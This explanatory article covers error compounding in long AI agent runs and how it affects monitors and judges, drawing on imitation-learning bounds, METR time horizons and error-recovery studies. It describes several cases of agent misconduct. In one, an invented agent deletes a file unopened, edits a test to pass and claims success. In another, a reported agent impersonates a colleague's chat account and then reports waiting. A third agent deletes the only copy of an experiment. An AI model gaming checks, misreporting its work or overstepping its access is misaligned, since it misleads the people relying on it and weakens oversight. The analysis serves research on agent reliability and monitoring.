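# How One Unusual Step Can Derail a Long AI Agent Run and Its Oversight

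## What an agent run is and when a step counts as unusual

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, editing files or calling other software. It reads the result of each action and then acts again, often for dozens or hundreds of steps with nobody watching closely. Each action changes what the model sees next, so one unusual step early on may affect everything after it, including the work of the systems that check the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, separates the agent itself (the model plus the prompting that turns its outputs into actions) from the harness, the surrounding software that runs the loop, executes the tools and stores memory.

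### The loop

The usual pattern for an agent run comes from *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, and then issues an action. The environment returns an observation, such as the contents of a file or an error message. Together, these make up one step. The thought adds to the text the model uses to decide what to do next, but changes nothing outside the model. The full sequence of steps on one task is called a trajectory, or run.

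*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The harness sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model asks for a tool, the harness runs it, appends the tool call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one, so at step 30 the model reads a record of the first 29 steps. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of asking for a tool. If the record exceeds a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in.

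In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the harness allows 40 steps. At step 3 the agent prints a start-up script, which loads every file in a settings folder. At step 5 it searches the source code for the name of one of those files and finds no match. At step 6 it concludes that the file is unused and deletes it without opening it. From step 9 onwards, commands fail with messages about a missing time-out value, and nothing in the record shows where that value used to be. The agent tries one repair after another. At step 39 it edits the test so that it passes, and at step 40 it reports that the problem is solved.

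### The two parts of the state

What the agent does at step 20 depends on the text it can read and on the condition of the files and services that its commands act on. Together these make up the state. Write $h_t$ for the history at step $t$, $e_t$ for the environment, $a_t$ for the action (with its thought) and $o_t$ for the observation. One step then looks like this:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$
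$$e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$$
$$o_{t+1} \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid e_{t+1})$$
$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action; here the policy is the language model. $T$ describes how the environment responds to an action, and $\Omega$ describes which part of the result the agent sees. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) models agents in much this way, as a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a standard model of making decisions without seeing the whole situation. The unseen part can be enormous. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an agent in a company's digital workspace, which may contain millions of files as well as service configurations and system logs, far more than fits in a prompt.

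The equations show two routes by which an action affects the future. The last line adds the action directly to the history. The second line applies it to the environment, which can affect any later observation. The policy responds only to $h_t$, so the model behaves identically in two different environments if they have produced the same observations so far. The agent is in this position just after step 6. Its history contains a thought that the file is unused, a delete command and, as is normal for delete commands, no output. The history would look the same if the file really had been unused. The difference appears in the text only at step 9, when a command needs the missing value.

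Definitions of "state" vary. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a model developer's technical report, defines it as the content of the context window, which is the text the model can process at one time. That suits training, because the policy can respond only to that text, but it excludes the missing file until some output reflects the file's absence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes both the agent's state and the environment's, and one of its cases shows why. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own record to the point before the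 renaming would remove the mistaken belief but would not change the account's name back.

### Unusual compared with what

A step is unusual, or off-distribution, if it is rare or absent in the data from which the agent, or the system watching it, learned. That data can be on-policy, meaning the model itself produced the runs, or off-policy, meaning the runs came from another source, often a stronger teacher model whose actions a student model learns to imitate.

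*Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains the drawback of learning only from a teacher's runs. These runs tend to be better than the student's own, but the student practises only in situations the teacher's choices created, never in the flawed intermediate ones its own choices will create. A good teacher would not have deleted the configuration file, so a student trained on its runs may never have seen a run in which a program lacks a setting because the agent removed it.

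*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) states that the student model's actions determine which states it encounters, so early errors can shift the rest of the run away from the training data. This appears in an analysis of when training on a teacher's runs works about as well anyway, so it describes a risk, not a regular outcome. Such a gap between training inputs and inputs in use is called covariate shift.

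A command that the agent runs every day may be new to its monitor, because the two learned from different data. Almost any long command is also unique if compared letter by letter, so it only makes sense to call a type of action rare in a type of situation, and someone has to decide how broad those types are.

### Rare, wrong and harmful steps

An unusual step can be correct and harmless. Suppose a test keeps failing although the code looks correct, and the agent prints the source file byte by byte and finds an invisible character inside a variable name. Few agents would try this, and it fills the history with hexadecimal digits, which may rarely appear in the middle of a repair in the model's training data.

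Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the most careful definition of a wrong step in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, for which people marked the mistakes in 2,518 agent runs. They count a step as an error if it meets three conditions: the agent commits to something that changes the state, rather than just looking around; the commitment is wrong on the evidence available at that point; and the commitment puts the run on a course that cannot end in a solution. The earliest step of this kind is the run's first mistake. Because they allow for a later step that offsets the error, the third condition probably means that the run cannot succeed unless the agent undoes the error.

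Step 6 meets the definition because the script that the agent printed at step 3 loads the whole settings folder. If the agent had never seen that script, and every reasonable check had suggested that the file was unused, the same deletion would have been bad luck. The definition doesn't consider how common a step is, so a set of labelled mistakes is an imperfect substitute for a set of unusual steps, and applying evidence about one to the other requires some care.

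Wrong steps can also be harmless. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, uses a simulated customer-support desk whose written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund. An agent that skips the check and refunds the correct amount to an eligible customer has made a wrong step, but nobody is worse off. The step need not be rare either, since a hasty agent might skip the check every time. Because a wrong step can be harmless, it differs from a failed run. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reserves "error" for a problem at one step and "failure" for the final outcome, and *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes successful runs that contain errors.

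Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates harm on a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, rates 0, damage like deleting rows from a production database rates 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company rates 10. The same article notes that a git push, which uploads code to a shared repository, can be routine or a leak depending on where the code lands. If a colleague made the team's private repository public an hour ago and nothing the agent has read reflects the change, a push is a common step and the right one given the agent's evidence, but it leaks the company's code.

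A good result can also hide harm. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved.

The deletion at step 6 is wrong and probably unusual. How harmful it is depends on whether version control holds a copy of the file. If it does, one command brings the file back.

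### Monitors and judges

A monitor checks an agent's actions or internal activity while the agent runs, and can block an action or raise an alarm. A judge is a model that grades a finished trajectory, either as a whole or step by step. Some systems do both, including the one Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built in *StepGuard*. It can read the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history so far and a proposed action, and rule on that action before the harness executes it. It can also read a completed run and identify the unsafe step. *DreamGuard* (2026) explains that the history matters because an action can look benign in isolation and still contribute to a hazard when combined with earlier steps.

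Designers sometimes limit what a monitor reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision, and they remove tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to enter through them. They accept that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. By August 2026 Anthropic had added some facts about the environment to the monitor's input, such as whether a repository is public and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the repository's current status. Other monitors read the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* contrasts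 these with monitors that have only the actions and final outputs.

Under Anthropic's original design, if the agent deletes the file with a shell command, the monitor receives the request to fix a test, followed by the search and the deletion. It does not receive the start-up script or the agent's reason for thinking the file unused. At step 39 it receives nothing, because the design exempts edits to files inside the project from checks on the grounds that people can review them later in version control.

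Judges differ in the same way. Mohammadi compares a judge that reads only the request and the agent's final reply with one that reads every step. In the deleted-file run, the first judge would read only a request to fix a test and a message that the test now passes.

Overseers' training data also has gaps. Real unsafe runs are rare, so Zheng and colleagues generate synthetic ones. Their software builds a run around one risky action, keeps the steps before it, and writes alternative continuations in which the agent refuses or finds a safe way to proceed. By design, the steps before the risky action contain no unsafe decisions. Rahman and colleagues instead train a judge on real runs with each step labelled correct or incorrect, so its examples include the steps that follow natural mistakes. Anthropic's monitor is a general-purpose model working from a long written prompt. The company tuned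 it to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, both of which had appeared in internal testing.

### The claim in three links

The idea that one unusual step can derail both a run and its oversight breaks into three links:

1. The step changes the state, through the history, the environment or both.
2. The changed state makes the agent's later actions worse than they would otherwise have been.
3. The changed state also makes monitors and judges less accurate.

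A step changes the agent's state almost by definition, since even a thought lengthens the history. The open questions are how large the change is, how long it lasts, and whether it takes the agent outside what its training covered.

To say that an unusual step affects later actions is a causal claim, and a run that goes wrong at step 6 and again at step 20 does not establish it. A hard or badly specified task could produce both mistakes without one causing the other. Showing influence requires comparing runs that differ in the early step and in little else. An unusual step could also help the run, since a failed command sometimes gives the agent the information it needs to correct itself.

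Showing that an unusual step affects an agent's later actions does not show that it also derails oversight. A missing file and a string of unexplained errors might make the run easier to flag, because it no longer resembles ordinary work. Or the monitor might approve the edited test and block the command that would have restored the file, because the record is unlike any it was trained on.

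## Why small error rates can grow with the length of a run

Long runs often fail even when no step influences any other. That case is a useful baseline for judging whether one step can spoil the steps after it.

### Independent errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the run. A run of $t$ steps then succeeds with probability

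$$P(\text{success}) = p^t$$

Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ and solving for $t$ gives the length that the agent completes with that probability:

$$t_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with a per-step success rate of $p = 0.99$ has a 50% chance of completing a run of about 69 steps, and at $p = 0.999$ that length rises to about 693. When errors are rare, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that errs a tenth as often can go about ten times as far. Requiring a higher chance of success shortens the run sharply. At $p = 0.99$, the agent has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 99% chance of completing only one.

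The formula $p^t$ holds if the error rate is constant, errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Agents meet none of these conditions. Reading a file is easier than deciding what to delete, so the error rate varies between steps. An agent that sees a test fail can fix its mistake, which raises the chance of success above $p^t$. Models also tend to make more errors once their own earlier errors are in their context. This tendency, called self-conditioning, lowers the chance of success.

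Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula in talks in 2023 to argue against building human-level AI out of language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a fixed chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

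That conclusion holds only if the error rate stays roughly where it is and errors can't be corrected. But a model can write a wrong line and replace it three lines later. Better training can also lower the error rate, and each halving of that rate doubles the length of the run that the agent can complete. How long a run language models can complete is therefore an empirical question, and researchers now have several years of measurements.

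### What the growth in task length shows

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs each agent on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

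*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative.

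The intervals are wide because the test contained few very long tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

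The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human completion times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These results contradict LeCun's conclusion but are compatible with the formula. If agents erred at a constant rate per minute of human work, a 50-minute horizon would mean an error rate of about 1.4% per minute, and a 12-hour horizon would mean about 0.1%. Under that assumption, the error rate fell by a factor of about 14 in roughly a year.

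Human minutes convert only loosely to agent steps. METR notes that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent that writes in one go what a person builds up over twenty edits has fewer chances to make a mistake. Part of the growth in time horizons may therefore come from agents doing the same work in fewer steps.

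METR's data also cast doubt on a constant error rate. Under $p^t$, the 50% length is about 3.1 times the 80% length, whatever the value of $p$. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Their ratio is about 5.5. The check is rough, because both figures come from a single fitted curve whose shape differs from that of $p^t$.

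Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's standard procedure is six runs per task. If the error rate were constant, an agent with GPT-5's horizon should succeed in all six runs on at most about 7% of such tasks and fail in all six on at most about 5%. Much of the variation must therefore come from differences between tasks. In many failed runs, the agent probably lacked an ability the task required and would have failed however often it tried. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also raise the ratio above 3.1.

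*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks and finds another departure from the formula. Difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, though a 30-minute task would have ten times as many chances to fail as a 3-minute one if errors arrived at a constant rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within this range, where a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. The ratio of 5.5 therefore deserves little weight on its own.

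Horizons may be much shorter on ordinary work than on METR's original tasks, which are self-contained and have results that software can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reconstructs a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success from a general index of AI capability and compares it with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

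Something other than accumulating errors may explain that gap. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and others may require judgment that the models lack from the start. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Such a task can fail at the first step if the model makes a poor choice of what to measure.

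### When an error leads to further errors

In the $p^t$ model, a run is over once an error occurs. In practice the agent carries on, and the harm from the error depends on what the agent does next. Research on imitation learning, in which a student policy learns to copy a teacher, gives a way to calculate that harm.

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, and let each step have a loss between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the student chooses a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states in the teacher's own runs. Until its first error, the student stays in the kind of states it trained on. An error can lead it into unfamiliar states (covariate shift), where its error rate may be high even if $\varepsilon$ is small. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong.

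An error at step $t$ can then cost as much as $T - t + 1$, counting the step itself. If the chance of a first error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the total extra cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the general bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

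$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the student's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the teacher's. They also note that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of the length.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a run of 100 steps, an agent that repairs every error at once makes about 1 wrong step on average. An agent that errs at the same rate but never recovers makes about 37. The second figure comes from adding up, over all steps, the probability that an error has already happened:

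$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right)$$

| Steps in the run | Expected wrong steps if each error is repaired at once | Expected wrong steps if no error is repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

About 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one error with or without repair, so the difference between 1 and 37 wrong steps comes entirely from what happens after an error. Without repair, a run five times as long (50 steps instead of 10) has about 20 times as many wrong steps. Growth slows in longer runs because a run can't contain more wrong steps than steps. For the same reason, the bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is informative only for runs shorter than $1/\varepsilon$ steps. At 100 steps it equals 100, the total number of steps in the run.

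Most real errors probably fall between these extremes. If the agent takes about five steps to recover from each error, a 100-step run contains between four and five wrong steps on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which the student predicts a sequence, using its previous output as input. Their formula matches a process in which a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it. With the same error rate and run length, that gives about 29 wrong steps.

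### Recoverability

A different bound applies if $\varepsilon$ measures the student's error rate in the states that its own actions produce. One way to reduce that rate is DAgger, a procedure introduced by Ross and colleagues, in which the teacher supplies the right action in those states and the student trains on the result. This bound also depends on how much damage one wrong action can do.

Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. This quantity measures recoverability, and a small $u$ means that mistakes are cheap to undo. Ross and colleagues prove that

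$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The proof uses runs in which the student takes the first few steps and the teacher takes the rest. If the student takes no steps, the cost is the teacher's. Giving the student one more step raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the student errs at that step. When the student takes all $T$ steps, these increases add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

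In the 40-step run with the deleted configuration file, a competent teacher can recover from the deletion in a step or two if version control holds a copy. If no copy exists and nobody can reconstruct the missing value, all 35 steps from the deletion onwards may be wasted. Then $u$ is close to $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

The two bounds use the same symbol $\varepsilon$ for different error rates, which makes the linear bound look better than it is. A student can err on 1% of steps in a teacher's runs and on 20% in situations created by its own mistakes. Putting 20% into the linear formula may give a larger number than putting 1% into the quadratic one. Also, $u$ is defined as if the teacher repairs the student's mistakes. A student that has never seen a missing configuration file might spend 30 steps on a problem that the teacher would solve in one. In the linear bound, those 30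 steps raise $\varepsilon$ and leave $u$ unchanged.

### Imitation with log loss

The quadratic bound gave researchers a reason to prefer interactive training, in which the teacher responds to the student's own states, over plain imitation of recorded runs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can do much better than the bound suggests. The paper studies log loss, which penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. Language models usually learn to predict text using this loss.

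Suppose the student picks its policy from a set $\Pi$ of candidates after seeing $n$ of the teacher's runs, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same state and the set contains the teacher's policy, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{expected reward lost} \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound on the loss depends on the maximum total reward, $R$, and not directly on the number of steps, $T$. For a task with a single pass or fail at the end, $R = 1$, so the same number of demonstrations is enough for a run of any length. If every step earns up to 1 point, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly with the length of the run. The older analysis had an extra factor of $T$ in both cases.

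A simple case with 1,000 deterministic candidate policies and 1,000 recorded runs of the teacher shows why this is possible. If a candidate disagrees with the teacher even once in the recordings, it gave zero probability to something the teacher did, so its log loss is infinite and training rules it out. A candidate that departs from the teacher in at least 1% of runs would match the teacher in all 1,000 recordings with probability at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Even with 1,000 such candidates, the chance that any survives is at most about 4%. The chosen policy therefore very probably matches the teacher from start to finish in more than 99% of runs, regardless of how many steps a run has.

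This is consistent with the quadratic bound. Ross and Bagnell started from a fixed error rate per step, so an error somewhere in the run becomes more likely as the run gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability of any error in the whole run. A longer recording has more steps where a bad candidate can be detected, and under their assumptions this offsets the extra opportunities for error.

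One of those assumptions is that the same parameters govern every step. Otherwise the student has to learn each step separately, and the extra factor of $T$ returns. Language models meet this assumption because they use the same weights at every step.

The assumption about the teacher is less realistic, because a language model used as a teacher usually samples its actions at random. Foster and colleagues prove that with random teachers and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the run's length. When the run is only graded pass or fail at the end, the number still does not depend on length, but halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

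The most doubtful assumption for language agents is that the student can represent the teacher's policy. A small model may be unable to represent a large one's policy, and human demonstrators use knowledge that never appears in the text the student reads. If even the best policy the student can represent disagrees with the teacher on some fraction of steps, a basic form of imitation can lose reward in proportion to that fraction times $RT$, and more data will not remove the loss. Log loss avoids the factor of $T$ only if the mismatch is small by a stricter measure.

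Foster and colleagues found that the effect of run length on loss varied by task. They trained students to control a walking figure and to play an Atari game, giving each student the same network design as its teacher so that it could represent the teacher's policy. Longer runs did not significantly increase the loss in these two tasks. In a third task, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and the loss grew with length. The researchers attribute this growth to the teacher's policy, which becomes more complex as sequences get longer. Long agent tasks may resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, because ten hours of software work rarely consists of the same short task repeated.

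Foster and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, interactive training cannot beat plain imitation in general, but they construct a two-step problem in which it does far better. The teacher's first action is very hard to predict, but correcting a wrong first action at the second step is easy to learn. A student that can practise the correction therefore needs few episodes, while one limited to recordings has to master the hard first action. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that learning to recover from a mistake can be easier than learning to avoid it.

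### Continuous actions

The problem is worse when actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joints. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a student's error in use can exceed its error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% at each step is nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps.

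The argument behind the log-loss result fails here because it depends on the student matching the teacher exactly. A student that outputs a torque of 2.001 where the teacher used 2 no longer matches the teacher, and nearly every run will contain a mismatch like this. The effect of these small deviations depends on whether they shrink or grow as the run continues.

Errors can grow even in a stable system, where disturbances fade if nobody interferes. The proof uses two systems that the student cannot distinguish using the teacher's data. Each has its own teacher, whose actions keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. A student that copies closely enough to do well on the teacher's data risks amplifying its own errors in one of the two systems. In a simulation of a system designed to be hard in this way, doing nothing produced larger errors than the learned policies at first,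 but smaller ones in the end.

The theorem applies when teacher and student are both smooth and deterministic, the student doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and it learns only from the teacher's runs. It also covers students that add the same random noise in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues find that more complex policies can avoid the exponential growth, for example by committing to several actions at a time. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the teacher's runs avoids the exponential growth.

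Most language agents choose among discrete tokens, so this theorem does not apply to them directly. Simchowitz and colleagues state that with discrete actions, errors compound at most polynomially with the length of the run. This limit applies to the total loss when the loss at each step is bounded. A single discrete error, such as one wrong character in a file path, can still make an agent delete the wrong folder.

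### What the bounds leave open for language agents

Current agents learn through reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the outcomes of its own attempts, and it has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes. A model trained this way has practised in states its own actions created, including some created by its mistakes. That brings it closer to the conditions of the linear bound, at least for mistakes that were common during training. An unusual step can still lead to a state that neither the teacher's runs nor the model's own practice covered.

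For such a state, even the log-loss guarantee gives little reassurance. It limits how often the student departs from the teacher, and the proof treats the full reward $R$ as lost in every run with a departure. An agent could follow its teacher perfectly in 99 runs out of 100, fail completely in the other, and still satisfy the guarantee.

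## How one mistake changes the steps that follow it

Theory alone can't predict what an agent does after an error. Rahman and colleagues studied this in the 2,518 runs in which they asked people to mark mistakes. In 1,851 runs, an agent worked on tasks in a Linux terminal, which the researchers call computer use. In 565, it fixed reported problems in real software projects, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The terminal and software runs average about 30 steps and come from five models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

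Two annotators separately looked for the first mistake in each run, judging each step by the evidence the agent had at the time, and a third settled disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also checked existing labels for all the other steps. The biology runs had no such labels, so the error rates below exclude them.

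A label applies only to the step itself, given the situation the agent has reached. In the run with the deleted configuration file, reading an error message carefully at step 10 is labeled correct, even though the file is still missing.

Wrong steps turned out to cluster strongly:

| Chance that the next step is wrong | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
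| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

### A chain with two states

These rates are enough to build a simple model, a Markov chain, in which the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. Let $p$ be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and $q$ the chance after a wrong one. A streak of wrong steps continues with probability $q$ each time, so its average length is

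$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

That gives about 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. Streaks of correct steps last $1/p$ steps on average, or about 33 in software engineering and 19 in computer use.

The chain also shows how quickly the influence of a mistake fades. In the long run, the share of wrong steps is

$$\pi = \frac{p}{1-q+p}$$

and the chance of a wrong step $k$ steps after an earlier wrong one is

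$$\pi + (1-\pi)(q-p)^k$$

| Steps after a wrong step | Chance of a wrong step, software engineering | Chance of a wrong step, computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Long-run share | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The effect of a wrong step is almost gone after ten steps. In total, one wrong step leads to about 0.6 more wrong steps later in the run in software engineering, and 1.1 more in computer use, than a correct step in its place would. This is far from the worst case, in which every remaining step is wrong.

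The chain's overall shares of wrong steps are fairly close to the real ones, 4.3% and 10.9%. It is less accurate about how mistakes are distributed across runs. For a terminal run of 31 steps, it gives an 18% chance of no mistakes, but annotators found none in 55% of the terminal runs. Differences in run length explain only part of this gap. Some runs must be much more prone to mistakes than others, but the chain treats all runs alike.

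In the chain, each step also depends only on the one before it. A false belief formed at step 6 can lead to a mistake at step 25, after 18 correct steps, but the chain would treat the second mistake as new. Most importantly, the chain cannot represent a task that has become impossible to complete.

### Returning to correct steps without solving the task

After a first mistake, agents never solve the task in 69.5% of runs. They recover in 72% of such runs in software engineering but in only 19% in computer use, although streaks of wrong steps in computer use are less than one step longer on average. The length of a streak is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent will recover. An agent can take many sensible steps after a mistake and still fail because its workspace no longer contains what it needs.

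These failures can be hard to see from the end of a run. In about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. That figure appears to include failed runs in which annotators marked no mistakes, where the last step counts as correct by definition.

Agents that use graphical interfaces and websites show a similar gap between fixing an error and finishing the task. Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,259 runs in *When to Intervene?* (2026) and found 1,403 errors. Language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as resolved once the agent removed it, or the obstacle it created, without outside help. On OSWorld, a set of desktop and browser tasks, agents resolved 54.8% of errors, typically within two steps. On a separate set of web tasks, a different agent resolved 32.8%, typically within three. Some repairs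 took up to 78 steps.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved every error in the run. They completed 18.0% when they resolved only some errors and 20.6% when they resolved none. Fixing some errors seems to help little if others remain.

Newer models may be better at recovering from errors. On OSWorld tasks where all three models under study made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.8% of them and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4%. The recovery rates Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 models may therefore understate those of current models.

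Agents may recover poorly because they don't notice their mistakes. In 38.5% of runs that contain a mistake, the agent never acknowledges the first one in its reasoning. When an agent does notice, it is usually because the environment printed an error message. Agents notice the mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven.

Yet noticing a mistake does not seem to be enough to recover from it. In both software engineering and computer use, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not, with a difference of at most two percentage points. Noticing appears harmful in the combined data because agents notice more often in computer use, where recovery is rare either way.

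Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two domains to feedback. Software agents miss their mistake in 76% of cases, but a failing test can expose it and a passing test can confirm the repair. Terminal agents usually detect that something is wrong but get less feedback to help them find a fix or check that it worked.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. The terminal tasks may simply have been harder. The researchers describe their results on recovery and on differences between domains as directional, because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

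### Failed runs without a decisive mistake

A large share of failures do not fit the picture of one mistake that ruins a run. In 588 runs, or about 43% of those that failed, annotators could not identify any decisive mistake. In the other direction, 343 runs contained a mistake and still solved the task. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
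| First mistake marked | 343 | about 780 |
| No mistake marked | about 800 | 588 |

Rahman and colleagues describe the 588 as diffuse failures, which build up over several weak decisions. An agent might choose a slow approach, test it lightly, and then spend too long on a minor detail. These steps may not count as errors under the definition, but together they can leave the task unfinished. Some of these agents may also have acted reasonably on misleading evidence, or lacked an ability the task required.

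Runs with a marked mistake fail 69.5% of the time, compared with about 42% for runs without one. The published percentages for each domain imply a smaller difference in software engineering, where the rates are about 28% and 23%, and a larger one in computer use, where they are about 81% and 49%.

A marked mistake is therefore a weak sign of failure in software engineering and a much stronger one in computer use. A hard task can cause both the mistake and the failure, so neither difference measures the effect of the mistake itself.

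Long runs can also go wrong without an earlier mistake. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer by inserting required steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude models. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate. An agent that forgets an instruction from 60 steps ago can break it even if every step so far has been correct. One of the study's failure categories covers mistakes that build on earlier ones, but a failed run can belong to several categories, so the counts don't show how many failures began with a single mistake.

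### Root and cascade faults

When a run contains several mistakes, some may follow from others. Rahman and colleagues had a language model read the software and terminal runs and classify 6,967 of the marked mistakes as root faults, which start a new problem, or cascade faults, which result from an earlier mistake. In the deleted-file run, the deletion is a root fault. If the agent later invented a time-out value to replace the missing one, that would be a cascade fault.

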